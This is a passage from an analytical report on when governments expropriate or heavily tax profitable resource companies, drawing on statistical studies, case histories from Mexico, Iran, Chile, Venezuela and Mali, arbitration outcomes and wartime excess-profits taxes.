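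Comparing a country with itself over time does not separate the effects of things that change together. Suppose army officers overthrow a government, close parliament and seize the oil company, which they had long wanted to control. The index of constraints falls in the same year, so the seizure will appear in a regression as an effect of closing parliament, though the officers might have seized the company even with parliament still sitting.

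The price result is also limited, because every country faces roughly the same world oil price. A sample with thousands of observations therefore contains only a few dozen different prices, one for each year. Most of the high prices come from a single boom in the 1970s and early 1980s, with a second boom at the very end of the longer samples. The price can help explain why so many governments acted in 1974, but not why some producers acted and others did not.

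### Contracts that leave the company the gains

Governments would be less tempted to expropriate during a price boom if their contracts already gave them most of the extra money. Stroebel and van Benthem examined whether contracts do this, using Wood Mackenzie's data on 2,468 contracts for 1,167 fields in 38 countries. They fed different oil prices into a tax simulator, held output fixed, and calculated how much more the state would receive per barrel if the price rose permanently by $1.

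At a price of $60, the state's share of an extra dollar was 63 cents in Norway, 55 cents in Algeria and 45 cents in Britain. Each country's share was almost the same at $100, and in nearly every country the state's revenue rises in a straight line with the price. Angola is the one clear exception. Its share rises from 65 to 76 cents because it ties part of its take to the company's rate of return.

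When output does not change, the state's and the company's income from a field both rise in a straight line with the oil price. This is because contracts rarely mention the price, and most take fixed percentages of production, revenue or profit. A state that receives 55 cents of each extra dollar gains $22 a barrel when oil goes from $60 to $100, while the company gains $18. On a field that produces 10 million barrels a year, the company makes another $180 million annually without drilling any new wells. If the price keeps rising, the company's gain will eventually exceed what the state would lose by seizing the field.

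Stroebel and van Benthem suggest several reasons why companies and governments don't agree on a steeper schedule. Officials tend to reuse existing taxes, and steep rates encourage companies to shift profits abroad. The subject is also awkward to raise, because a company that asks about future seizure seems distrustful, and a government that wants its share to rise with the price may appear to be threatening to break the contract otherwise. Industry experts told them that the people who designed these contracts had not fully considered the effects of prices like those of 2008.

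Countries differ in how much of the price risk they bear. The state's share of an extra dollar is about 5 cents lower where constraints on the executive are one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between countries). A trusted government can let the company keep more in good years in return for better payments in bad ones. Stroebel and van Benthem add in VoxEU that countries with 30 more investment treaties, which give foreign companies a legal remedy against seizure, receive about 2 cents less of each extra dollar.

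These differences are small, and institutions explain little of the variation between contracts. Norway has strong political checks, yet only four of the other 37 countries take a larger share of an extra dollar. Such checks evidently do not stop a state from collecting most of the gains from a boom, as long as companies knew the terms when they invested.

The contracts also make it harder to measure how institutions affect the risk of seizure. In countries where companies fear seizure, the contracts tend to give the state more when prices are high, which makes seizure less tempting. If every country used the same contract, weak institutions would probably lead to more seizures than the data show.

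### How much each condition changed the risk

Stroebel and van Benthem then returned to the list of seizures that Guriev and colleagues had used, and found that the earlier sample included many countries that produced no oil or gas. Such a country can't seize an oil field, so counting it as a case of restraint is misleading. The list also contained some expropriations in countries with no production that year, perhaps of refineries or other businesses outside production. Restricting the sample to producers reduced it from 3,836 to 2,641 country-years.

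In the version that also adjusts for income and current production, a rise of one standard deviation in the oil price adds 0.84 percentage points to a country's yearly chance of expropriating. Local production experience, measured by all the oil and gas the country has extracted so far, adds 0.79 points. Stronger constraints on the executive lower the chance by 0.45 points, but this estimate is not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to random variation. A higher Investment Profile Score, another index of institutional quality, lowers the chance by 0.7 points, and this estimate is significant.

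Constraints may matter as much as prices. The published standard error implies a 95% range for the effect of constraints from a reduction of about 1.1 points to an increase of about 0.2, and an effect as large as that of prices falls well within this range.

The result for constraints also depends on the adjustment for income and production. Without it, constraints have a strong and significant effect, while the oil price has no significant effect. Adding the adjustment shrinks the estimated effect of constraints by three-quarters and makes the price significant. Rich countries usually have strong constraints, so it is hard to separate the effect of constraints from the effect of wealth. If good institutions helped to make those countries rich, the adjustment also removes part of the effect of constraints that it is meant to isolate.

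The Investment Profile Score also leaves the question open, because it assesses investment risk and includes the risk of expropriation as one component. An analyst who expects a seizure will lower the score, so the score predicts the seizure without explaining it. The scores also begin only in 1984, after the great wave of expropriations had passed.

The finding on production experience fits the idea that a state loses less by seizing an oil field it can run itself. But a country that has extracted a lot of oil also tends to have more wells and pipelines worth taking, so the measure reflects the value of those assets as well as the state's skill.

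Bad management may cost a state less in oil than in other industries. Stroebel and van Benthem cite estimates that national oil companies are 21% to 48% less efficient than private ones. They calculate that this inefficiency wastes at most about a tenth of the oil's value, because oil is so cheap to pump. That is far less than the 40% of rent lost in the earlier worked example. However, Çakır Melek finds significant productivity losses in countries that nationalised.

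Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, measured nationalisation differently, as the founding of a majority state-owned national oil company, in 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. When the oil price rises from its average to three standard deviations above it, the estimated yearly chance of nationalisation rises from about 1% to 4%. A change from full autocracy to full democracy lowers that chance from 3% to less than 1%. Mahdavi describes the evidence for an effect of the oil price as strong, and the evidence for an effect of domestic political constraints as weak to modest.

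Prices help to predict when a seizure will happen, but a country's political system is a better guide to its long-run risk and could easily matter more over the life of an investment. A yearly risk of 4% during a five-year boom adds up to about an 18% chance of nationalisation, compared with 5% at normal prices. A country that remains an autocracy for twenty years at a yearly risk of 3% has a 46% chance, compared with less than 18% for a democracy. (These figures treat each year's risk as independent.)

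Mahdavi's estimates could rise at the right time and still be low. The estimated probability that Bolivia would nationalise its oil and gas rose from 0.2% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2006, the year it did so. For the United States, the estimate peaked at 10% in 1974, and the US never nationalised its oil. An event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this is only weak evidence against the model. But the model was fitted mostly to data from other kinds of countries, and 10% may have been too high for a rich democracy with mostly domestic oil companies.

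### New rulers, imitation and resentment

Kennedy finds that 28 of more than 300 regimes carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. Sixteen of the 28 had come to power violently, usually in countries that depended heavily on foreign companies or a former colonial power. Three more had won independence after long, violent struggles. Seven had gained power through elections or popular independence movements, and the last two were trying to placate radicals at home.

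Kennedy argues that rulers who have overthrown a discredited government often regard its contracts as discredited too. Nearly all of the 28 regimes also had the army's support and no strong opponents. Kennedy's case histories provide more detail than a regression would. But they mainly compare governments that seized a lot with those that seized a little, so we learn less from them about how many similar regimes seized nothing.

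Kennedy also thinks that rulers struggling to survive rarely attempt anything as disruptive as mass expropriation. Mahdavi's 2020 book *Power Grab* argues nearly the opposite, that leaders nationalise oil and minerals to stay in power because the immediate revenue buys political support, even if the industry earns less later. Mahdavi's 2014 article found no clear effect of a regime's age, but this is weak evidence for either view, because an old regime can have an insecure leader.

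*Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (Wilson and Wright, 2017) finds that legislatures are associated with lower expropriation risk in many autocracies, but with higher risk where one person dominates the regime. A legislature that the ruler controls offers investors little protection. Studies that count every legislature as a check on the ruler may therefore underestimate how much real checks reduce the risk.

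Takeovers in other countries also influenced whether governments expropriated. *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (Kobrin, 1985) argues that Mexico's takeover in 1938 and Iran's in 1951 discouraged others because the oil companies shut both countries out of world markets. It argues that takeovers in North Africa in 1971 encouraged others by showing that the companies could no longer do this. Mahdavi's figures fit this argument. Nationalisations in one year made others more likely the next, especially in the same region, and the effect faded after about two years.

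However, imitation is hard to distinguish from a shared cause. If oil companies had lost their power to punish anyone, several governments might have noticed independently and acted at about the same time. Mahdavi adjusts for the oil price, but not for this change in the companies' power.

Resentment over the division of oil revenue probably mattered too, although the evidence is thinner. Mahdavi's estimate of the risk of nationalisation rises from 1% to nearly 5% a year when a country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Mahdavi uses membership as a stand-in for the feeling that companies were keeping too much, but concedes that it is a rough one. Countries already planning to take control of their oil had good reason to join. Mahdavi also compares Iran with its neighbour Saudi Arabia. In the years before 1951, Iran received about 27% of the revenue and Saudi Arabia about 62%. Iran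 nationalised in 1951 and Saudi Arabia waited until 1974.

What leaders consider fair depends on the deals that other producing countries get, according to a research summary from ISEP, an energy policy programme at Johns Hopkins University. If so, a company that gives one government better terms should expect others to ask for the same.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Nationalisation is rare. Mahdavi counts only 45 cases since the 1930s, so a few doubtful ones can change a result. Rarity also makes it harder to compare countries with themselves over time, because the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes drops any country that never nationalised, since its outcome never varies. Guriev and colleagues kept these countries by using a simpler linear model, which can produce impossible probabilities, such as negative ones. Mahdavi instead assumed that countries' baseline risks vary around a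 common average, and combined the data with estimates from experts and earlier research. Mahdavi also tried several other methods and found effects in the same directions, which is reassuring, though all the methods used the same few events.

Kobrin counts expropriations by "act", defined as the forced sale of any number of foreign firms in one industry, one country and one year. The seizure of a giant copper company in Chile therefore counts as one act, and so could the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka. Measuring the value of the seized property would be better, but GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found complete figures virtually impossible to obtain for its report *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*.

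Mahdavi's measure has the opposite problem, because it counts founding a state oil company as nationalisation even when the state seizes no one's property. Canada counts as nationalising in 1975, when it created Petro-Canada, and Norway would count by the same rule for founding Statoil.

These lists also leave out governments that take most of a windfall through an ordinary tax, which is an even bigger gap. Strong constraints might therefore reduce recorded expropriations only by leading governments to tax instead. That would support the view that constrained governments tax and settle, but it would not mean that companies keep more of their profits.

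Causation can also run the other way, from a country's risk of expropriation to its mix of foreign investment. Hajzler finds that natural resources made up 35% of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16% in others, even though resources were not much more important to their economies. Hajzler's explanation for why investors put so much into the riskiest industry in the riskiest countries is that the governments attract them by selling mineral rights cheaply. In the 1990s, for example, Venezuela cut the royalty on many oil projects to 1% of revenue.

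When prices rise, rights that were sold cheaply produce very high profits and the government is tempted to expropriate, as in Engel and Fischer's cycle. Weak institutions are partly responsible for the large profits in such cases, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the seizure. The cycle helps explain why Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela have each nationalised oil or mining more than once.

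Seizure can also weaken institutions. Some political scientists see the takeovers of the 1970s as a turning point that gave autocrats control of oil money. A ruler with that money has less need to answer to anyone, so some of the association between oil nationalisation and autocracy may have developed after the takeovers.

The samples provide the least evidence about the countries where most frontier AI companies are based. Kobrin's all-industry list covers developing countries, and Guriev and colleagues count only foreign-owned companies, so neither includes Britain's takeover of its own coal mines in 1947. Mahdavi includes rich countries, but they contributed few nationalisations, and even fewer in which the state took a domestic company without its owners' consent. The main samples also end by 2006, before the most recent commodity booms.

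| Condition | Effect on the chance of expropriation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oil or mineral price above trend | Raises it | Fairly strong for timing, though it rests on very few booms |
| Weak constraints on the executive | Raises it | Moderate; the direction is consistent, but the size depends on how researchers adjust for income |
| Natural-resource industry | Raises it | Strong for foreign companies in developing countries |
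| Long local experience of production | Raises it | Moderate; experience is an indirect measure of skill |
| New regime after a coup, revolution or independence struggle | Raises it | Moderate; mostly from case histories |
| Recent takeovers in other countries | Raises it | Moderate; hard to separate from shared causes |
| Sense that the company's share is unfair | Probably raises it | Weak; rests on OPEC membership and a comparison of two countries |
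| High income per head | Lowers it | Moderate; hard to separate from good institutions |
| Investment treaties | Probably lower it | Weak; the evidence concerns contract terms, not seizures |
| High foreign investment per head | Unclear | Weak; no significant effect on seizures |
| Company operating in its own rich, constitutional state | Unknown | Almost no cases in these samples |

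## Why some takeovers were settled and others ended in rupture

The lists behind these statistics record when a government took over a company, but not how much it paid, how long the dispute lasted or what happened to the oil. Individual cases provide those details. Comparing pairs of cases that share a region, a decade or a company reduces the differences between them, although several remain in every pair.

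### Mexico in 1938 and Venezuela in the 1940s

President Lázaro Cárdenas seized Mexico's foreign oil companies on March 18, 1938. Most of the companies were barely profitable, so large profits can't explain the seizure. *The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011) finds that Mexican output fell every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water flooded the fields. Mexican Petroleum, the main American-owned producer, lost money for most of the 1930s. Taxes on crude production were only about a tenth of its value.

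The dispute was over wages. In March 1938 a federal labour board awarded Mexican oil workers an extra $7.3 million a year and more control over staffing. The companies reported a combined profit of $3.7 million for 1936, but the government put it at $15.4 million and accused them of hiding the rest by underpricing sales to their own affiliates. When the companies refused to pay the award, workers began seizing loading terminals, and Cárdenas nationalised the industry to keep it running.

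Maurer thinks the American companies held out because they had little to lose in Mexico. Conceding might have encouraged unions and governments in places where they had better oil fields, such as Venezuela. They also expected the US government to protect them.

The oil companies' countermeasures mostly failed. They tried to have Mexican oil cargoes impounded abroad, but American, Belgian and Dutch courts refused to act against a foreign government. The US Treasury had more success by suspending its purchases of Mexican silver. Silver had supplied 24% of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes.

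One American company, Sinclair, settled separately in 1940 for $8 million and a discount of 25 cents a barrel on 20 million barrels of oil, worth about $13 million in all. The others waited until 1942, when two experts appointed by the governments valued their property at $24 million. According to the US State Department, Mexico eventually paid about $29 million. Time's *Gram of Flesh* reported that the $24 million valuation was about an eighth of what the companies claimed and almost three times what Cárdenas had said the property was worth.

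The companies' claim was probably the less realistic of the two. Standard Oil of New Jersey (now ExxonMobil) had bought its Mexican business for about $19.2 million in 1938 money and received about $19.4 million for it. The British-controlled Mexican Eagle, which owned the one promising field, did better still. It settled in 1947 for $81.5 million, after the United States had let Mexico know that new loans depended on a deal. Allowing for inflation and the long wait, Maurer values the payments at $43.6 million in 1938 terms, compared with a stock market value of $12.2 million in 1936. (The share price may already have been low because investors feared trouble, in which case the comparison flatters the settlement.)

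Mexico gained little money from the seizure. Excluding petrol duty, its real oil revenue exceeded its level before the seizure in only one of the first eight years. By 1944 the workers' real pay was about what it had been in 1937.

In 1943 Venezuela also demanded more from its oil companies, and Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest of them, agreed. A new law, meant to split profits about equally, raised royalties from around a tenth of output to a sixth and added an income tax. In return, the companies exchanged their old concessions, some of which had doubtful legal titles, for new ones lasting forty years. A second law in 1948 guaranteed the state at least half of the profits. By then output had risen from about 490,000 barrels a day to 1.3 million.

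Standard Oil's Venezuelan fields were among its most valuable, so it had far more to lose from a break with the government than it had in Mexico. The US government wanted oil for the war and pressed the companies to compromise. Venezuela's demand for a share of profits was also easier to accept than Mexico's demand for higher wages, because profit payments would shrink in a bad year and wages would not. But the two cases are not independent, since Venezuela's government knew that the companies had just lost their Mexican fields.

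### Iran in 1951 and the purchase of Aramco

Equal profit-sharing reached the Middle East in December 1950, when Aramco, which was owned by four American companies, agreed to it with Saudi Arabia. The owners lost almost nothing by agreeing, because the United States let them subtract Saudi income tax from their American tax. Between 1950 and 1951, Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia rose from about $66 million to $110 million, while its American tax fell from about $50 million to $6 million.

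The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (the former Anglo-Persian) had no such protection. The British government was still its majority owner and also taxed its profits, so any concession to Iran would cost Britain money. The company offered modest improvements in 1949 but was not willing to split profits equally until early 1951. By then Iran's parliament was about to nationalise the oil industry, and it did so in March.

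Iran now had the wells and the world's largest refinery, but no tankers and few customers. Britain withdrew its staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the large oil companies replaced Iranian oil with oil from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. Mexico had survived a boycott by selling to its own drivers, but Iran's home market was far too small for that.

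The United States and Britain backed a coup that removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in August 1953. Under the settlement of October 1954, Iran kept legal ownership, a group of foreign companies ran the industry, and the two sides split profits equally. Anglo-Iranian received a 40% share of the group. Most of its compensation came from its competitors, the group's other members, which paid it about $600 million, mostly as ten cents on each barrel. Iran owed it £25 million over ten years. After three and a half years, Iran had the same profit share that its neighbour had negotiated without a rupture.

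Saudi Arabia took over Aramco much later, raising its stake from 25% in 1973 to 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980. It paid roughly net book value, which is what the owners had spent on the assets minus depreciation. Taxes had already captured most of the profit. From late 1974, the main Gulf producers charged a 20% royalty and an 85% income tax. On a barrel that sold for $11 and cost 25 cents to pump, the state would collect about $9.47 and the company would keep $1.28.

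The owners therefore sold an asset that the state had already made much less valuable. They kept access to the oil and earned fees for running the fields. Saudi output rose from 3.8 million barrels a day in 1970 to almost 10 million in 1980.

The stages did not follow the original plan, however. The 1972 agreement would have given the state a majority only in the early 1980s, but the price jump of 1973 made those terms look far too generous to the companies, and Saudi Arabia demanded new ones within two years. Venezuela's nationalisation of the same decade was also gradual, and *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* finds that it took 17 years.

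### Kennecott and Anaconda in Chile

In the 1960s Chile's government wanted a share of the large American-owned copper mines. Kennecott sold the government 51% of the El Teniente mine for about $80 million and lent the money back to expand the mine. The state guaranteed the loan. Kennecott also sold future copper to customers in Europe and Asia and borrowed from foreign banks against those contracts, so that anyone who seized the mine would have to deal with those customers and banks. As part of the deal, Chile cut El Teniente's tax rate from more than 80% to about 44%. The state then received about 73% of profits through taxes and its shares.

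Anaconda, the other large producer, refused to share ownership of its main mines until 1969, when it sold the state a 51% stake in them. The state was to pay over twelve years.

Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalise what remained. Engel and Fischer quote President Salvador Allende telling the United Nations the following year that Chile had confiscated nothing, and had only subtracted from the compensation any profits above 12% a year since 1956. Officials started from a mine's book value, treated 12% of it as a fair annual profit, and deducted everything the company had earned beyond that.

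Allende's formula deducted past profits above 12% of book value a year from the compensation owed to the companies. If a mine had a constant book value of 100 and earned 30 a year for 15 years, the deduction would be 18 a year, or 270 in total. That is more than the mine's book value, so the company would receive nothing. Under the same assumptions, so would any company that had averaged more than about 18.7% a year. The companies had already paid tax on these profits at the rates then in force, so the formula worked like a retroactive tax of 100% on everything above 12%. Allende set the deductions at $774 million, more than the book value of the two companies' main mines.

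The formula wiped out both companies' claims for their remaining shares. Kennecott's alliances did not save its claim, but they did protect its loan. Kennecott obtained a court order against Chilean property in New York, and within a year of the nationalisation Chile agreed to honour the debt. Later in 1972 the company pursued cargoes of El Teniente copper through European courts.

Eden and colleagues, citing a 1973 study by Theodore Moran, report that Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation and that Anaconda, which had built no domestic alliances, received none. But after a military coup in September 1973, the new government agreed in 1974 to pay Anaconda about $253 million and Kennecott a further $68 million. Kennecott's alliances therefore brought it earlier and more certain payment, while Anaconda's payment depended on a change of regime, which no company can plan on.

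Chile's copper output rose by about 6% between 1970 and 1973, partly because of new mines that the companies had begun before the seizure.

### Six companies in Venezuela in 2007

Venezuela's heavy-oil projects had paid the 1% royalty of the 1990s and a 34% income tax. As oil prices rose, President Hugo Chávez's government raised the royalty to a third and the income tax to 50%. If a barrel sells for $50 and costs $15 to produce, the state would take about 35% of the $35 surplus at the old rates and about 74% at the new ones. In 2007 the government also required the state oil company, PDVSA, to own at least 60% of each project. With a 60% stake, the state's share of the surplus in this example would rise to about 90%.

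All six foreign companies faced this demand from Venezuela in the same months, which makes them the cleanest comparison in the record. Total cut its share of one project from 47% to about 30%, Statoil cut its share from 15% to about 10%, and together they received roughly $1.1 billion. Chevron and BP kept their percentages because their stakes were already small enough, but they lost their say in how the projects were run. Exxon and ConocoPhillips refused the terms and left, and Venezuela took their shares.

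The size of the loss does not fully explain which companies stayed. ConocoPhillips had the most to give up, with half of one project and 40% of another. But Total stayed even though it gave up more than Exxon, which held about 42%, would have had to. Exxon also had contracts with dozens of other governments that were watching what it would accept.

The companies described their exit as a defence of contracts. Boué, in *Enforcing Pacta Sunt Servanda?*, is sceptical of this account and presents the exit as the companies' own decision, after Venezuela had restructured the projects to match a 2001 law. Kahale (2010), in *The Uproar Surrounding Petroleum Contract Renegotiations*, adds that many governments raised oil taxes in those years, but that Bolivia and Venezuela also changed the structure of every contract. (Kahale has represented Venezuela against the oil companies.)

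Companies that stayed in Venezuela did not always profit. Total and Statoil's successor gave up their shares in 2021 for a token sum, and Total recorded a loss of $1.38 billion. Chevron stayed and became the most important foreign producer in the country. Venezuelan output fell from between 2.4 and 3.2 million barrels a day in 2007, depending on the source, to about half a million in 2020. The loss of Exxon and ConocoPhillips can explain only a small part of this decline. PDVSA had already dismissed about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002–03, and low prices and American sanctions caused much of the later decline.

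### What arbitration recovered

Exxon and ConocoPhillips both went to international arbitration, where private tribunals decide disputes between companies and states. They brought claims against Venezuela under investment treaties at ICSID, a World Bank body, and claims against PDVSA under their contracts at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).

The ICC awarded Exxon $907.6 million at the end of 2011. LatinFinance's *ICC Awards $907.6m to Exxon for Venezuelan Assets* (2012) reports that PDVSA expected to pay only about $255 million in new money, after deducting debts and $300 million that Exxon had frozen in a New York account. Exxon claimed $14.5 billion at ICSID and Venezuela offered $353 million, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The tribunal awarded $1.6 billion in 2014, and both sides called it a victory.

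Three years later a review committee annulled most of that award, and any new one had to allow for the ICC money (Cleary Gottlieb, *Venezuela Watch*). In 2023 a second ICSID tribunal set compensation at $984.5 million, of which only $77 million was still due (Bloomberg, *Exxon Awarded $77 Million in $1.4 Billion Venezuela Claim*, 2023). Exxon's lawyers, Steptoe, say that settling a first award in 2020 brought Exxon more than $1 billion. This probably overlaps with the ICC money, so Exxon seems to have collected more than $1 billion in total, a small fraction of its claim.

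ConocoPhillips won far more and has collected less. An ICSID tribunal awarded it $8.7 billion in 2019, later reduced to $8.5 billion, and a committee upheld the award in January 2025. The ICC had already awarded it about $2 billion. PDVSA agreed to pay the ICC award in instalments and then defaulted, according to a letter from ConocoPhillips (2026) to members of Congress, which put the company's outstanding claims at about $12 billion with interest. By June 30, 2026, 19 years after the seizure, the company had received $795 million according to its quarterly report (ConocoPhillips), or about 6% of what Venezuela owed it.

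The main asset within the creditors' reach is Citgo, an American refining company that PDVSA owns. A US court has approved the sale of Citgo's parent for $5.9 billion to the winning bidder, Amber Energy (Blum, 2026, *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*), an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. In October 2026, appeal judges seemed unconvinced by arguments against the sale (Law360, *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*). Gold Reserve, a mining company with its own claim against Venezuela, has since asked the court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing an offer of $12.13 billion (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). The US Treasury is also holding off a separate group of bondholders until December 18 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*).

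The courts have changed since 1938, when they refused to help the companies that Mexico had expropriated. Maurer regards this as the main difference between that dispute and modern ones. A state with valuable property abroad can lose it if it refuses to pay an award, which qualifies Thomas and Worrall's point that a tribunal can't extract more than a state is willing to pay. But a state without such property can ignore an award for a long time.

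The delay matters as much as the amount. Suppose a tribunal awards a company 100 and the state pays twelve years after the seizure, when 5% interest has raised the bill to 180. A government that values a payment due next year at 95% of one due now regards this as a cost of about 97 today. For a ruler who expects to lose office soon and values next year's payment at only 80%, the cost is about 12. Arbitration therefore deters patient governments much more than impatient ones, which are more likely to seize companies.

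A later government can also have to pay for a takeover. In 2017 Venezuela still faced more than 20 ICSID cases over alleged nationalisations. In June 2026 an American appeals court upheld another award of more than $100 million to an oil investor from Barbados (Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*).

### Barrick in Mali and Tanzania

Mali's military government adopted a mining code in 2023 that entitled the state to more of the industry's income. It also demanded back taxes from foreign companies. Barrick, a Canadian company, owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines, and the state owned the other 20%. The government detained Barrick employees, blocked the company's gold exports and seized about three tonnes of gold. Barrick had already begun arbitration when it halted production in January 2025. In June a Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator.

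The two sides settled in November 2025, and Barrick regained control the next month. It reportedly agreed to pay about $430 million and drop the arbitration, and it kept its 80% stake. Ecofin Agency's *Barrick’s Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026) puts output at about 190,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, compared with 723,000 in all of 2024. A year's output at the 2024 rate would have sold for about $2.5 billion at 2025 prices, so the stoppage delayed income worth far more than the payment.

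The truce has lasted a year so far. In September 2026 Barrick reached a deal with its unions that averted a strike, according to *Complexe aurifère de Loulo-Gounkoto* (2026). On November 25 Barrick's new international chief met Mali's prime minister and promised to respect the 2023 code (Mann, *Barrick Chief Meets Mali Prime Minister*, 2026).

Barrick had already had a similar dispute in Tanzania, where in 2017 the government banned its subsidiary from exporting unrefined ore and presented a tax bill of $190 billion. The two sides settled by early 2020 for $300 million, a 16% state shareholding and an equal division of the mines' economic benefits. In October 2026 Tanzania renewed the licences for one of the mines, North Mara, for 15 years (Lazenby, 2026, *Barrick secures 15-year North Mara licences in Tanzania*). Although Mali's rulers had taken power in a coup and Tanzania's had won elections,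 both used the threat of a takeover to get better terms and then let the company keep operating.

### Which explanations survive

| Case | State's take, before and after | What the company received | Time to settlement | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1938 | About a tenth of the value of crude, then all of a small surplus | $24 million for most US companies, $81.5 million for Mexican Eagle, before interest | 2 to 9 years | Fell by about a fifth in the first year |
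| Venezuela, 1943–48 | Royalty of around a tenth, then at least half of profits | New forty-year concessions | No break | Nearly tripled |
| Iran, 1951 | About 27% of revenue, then half of profits | £25 million from Iran and about $600 million from other companies | 3½ years | Fell by 97% by 1952, then recovered |
| Saudi Arabia, 1973–80 | More than half of profits, then nearly all | Net book value, fees and access to oil | No break | More than doubled from 1970 |
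| Chile, 1971 | About 73% at El Teniente, then all | Kennecott: its loan and $68 million; Anaconda: $253 million | About 3 years | Little change by 1973 |
| Venezuela, 2007: Total and Statoil | About 35% under the 1990s taxes, then about 90% | $1.1 billion and minority shares | Within a year | National output later collapsed, mostly for other reasons |
| Venezuela, 2007: Exxon and ConocoPhillips | The same 35%, then all | Exxon: over $1 billion; ConocoPhillips: $795 million so far | More than a decade; ConocoPhillips still unpaid | As above |
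| Mali, 2023–25 | A 20% stake and taxes, then the same stake and higher taxes | Kept 80%, but paid about $430 million | Nearly 2 years | About half the earlier rate in 2026 |

A state that needs a company's skill and markets may still break with it. Iran needed Anglo-Iranian's tankers and customers more than almost any other state in the table needed its company, and it nationalised anyway. But the need affected what happened next. Iran went back to foreign operators, and Mali returned its mines to Barrick after trying an administrator. Mexico, which could sell its oil at home, never gave the fields back. Saudi Arabia recognised its need in advance and kept Aramco's owners on as contractors. These four cases fit the pattern, but Iran's is hard to interpret because a coup came between the boycott and the settlement.

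The evidence that gradual takeovers prevent rupture is weaker. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela both moved gradually and avoided a rupture, but Chile bought 51% of the mines first and then seized the rest without paying for the shares. A government in no hurry to break with a company will choose to move in stages, so the stages may be a sign of good relations more than a cause of them. They also protect the company less than they seem to, since Saudi Arabia abandoned the agreed timetable as soon as the oil price rose.

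Outside allies helped companies get paid in Mexico, Iran and Chile, and foreign courts have given ConocoPhillips a chance to recover money through Citgo. No ally prevented the seizure in any of these cases. Allies may make a rupture more likely, because a company that expects rescue has less reason to compromise. Maurer explains the American companies' defiance in Mexico this way, and treaty claims may also have made Exxon and ConocoPhillips less willing to compromise in 2007.

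An ally's help can also go well beyond compensation. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took effective control of the country's oil industry. It now holds the proceeds from oil sales in an American account and approves how Venezuela spends them (Lee and Goodman 2026, *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*). Venezuela also changed its oil law in January, and by September Exxon was reportedly in talks about returning (Lopez 2026, *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes*). ConocoPhillips's chief executive wants the company's money back before it drills new wells, according to Bloomberg's *ConocoPhillips Wants Venezuelan Payback Before Drilling for Oil* (2026).

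Firms without a powerful ally have done worse under the new arrangement. Martín and Singer (2026) report in *How Venezuela pushed aside a local oil company* that a California company won contracts for six oil fields that a Venezuelan family had controlled weeks earlier.

A leader's need for a public break is the hardest of these explanations to test, because without evidence of the motive from before the break, it is too easy to infer it from the break itself. Vivoda (2008) explains Chávez's renationalisation as a way to stay in power, much as Mahdavi explains others. That is plausible, but Chávez gave all six companies the option of remaining, and four accepted. Mexicans came to celebrate the 1938 expropriation as a patriotic triumph, but Maurer finds that it resulted from a labour dispute that got out of control, not from a grand plan. Mali's rulers had strong reasons to want a popular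 victory over a foreign company, but they still made a deal.

Company flexibility is the best-supported explanation for which companies left and which stayed. The four companies that stayed in Venezuela in 2007 were more willing to compromise than the two that left. Aramco's owners were more willing than Anglo-Iranian in 1950, and Standard Oil was more willing in Venezuela than in Mexico. But this willingness depended on what a compromise would cost. Aramco's owners could pass the cost on to the US Treasury, while Standard Oil compromised only where its fields were valuable. A company is least likely to compromise when the precedent would hurt it more elsewhere than losing the disputed asset would.

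These comparisons rest on about a dozen companies in seven countries, and the cases are not independent because the participants learned from one another. In 1943, Venezuela's officials used the memory of Mexico's takeover, and they later sent a delegation to the Middle East to promote equal profit-sharing. The cases are also all famous disputes, so they leave out the many governments that asked for a little more and got it without attracting much attention.

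## What windfall taxes raised and how companies responded

Most governments that want more money from a very profitable company tax it. Windfall taxes are easier to judge than negotiated settlements because finance ministries publish their revenue forecasts and the amounts they collect. Several taxes on measured profit have raised about as much as ministers forecast. The best-known American windfall tax, which was based on the price of oil rather than profit, raised about a fifth of its forecast.

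### Excess profits in wartime

Denmark and Sweden introduced the first modern excess profits taxes in 1915. People called the Danish one the "stew tax" because it fell mainly on companies exporting food to Germany. By 1917, about seventeen countries had such a tax, according to Hodge's *The History of Excess Profits Taxes Not as Effective or Harmless*.

To tax excess profit, governments had to define normal profit. They used two definitions, the company's average profit in the years before the war and a fixed return on the capital its owners had invested, usually between 5% and 10%.

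Suppose two companies each have capital of 100. The first earned 20 a year before the war and now earns 30, while the second earned 2 and now earns 12. Each has an excess of 10 over its past earnings, but the excess over an 8% return on capital is 22 for the first and 4 for the second. The past-earnings method isolates what the war added, but it exempts any monopoly profits a company was already earning.

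Britain let each company use whichever standard was higher, and taxed profits above it at 50% at first and 80% by 1917. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, report that the tax supplied 32% of government revenue in 1918. They also cite estimates that British companies' average pre-tax return on equity rose from 10.1% before the war to 25.8% in 1915–18, while the after-tax return rose from 9.8% to 14.8%. Taxes therefore took about two-thirds of the increase, but owners still earned higher returns than before the war.

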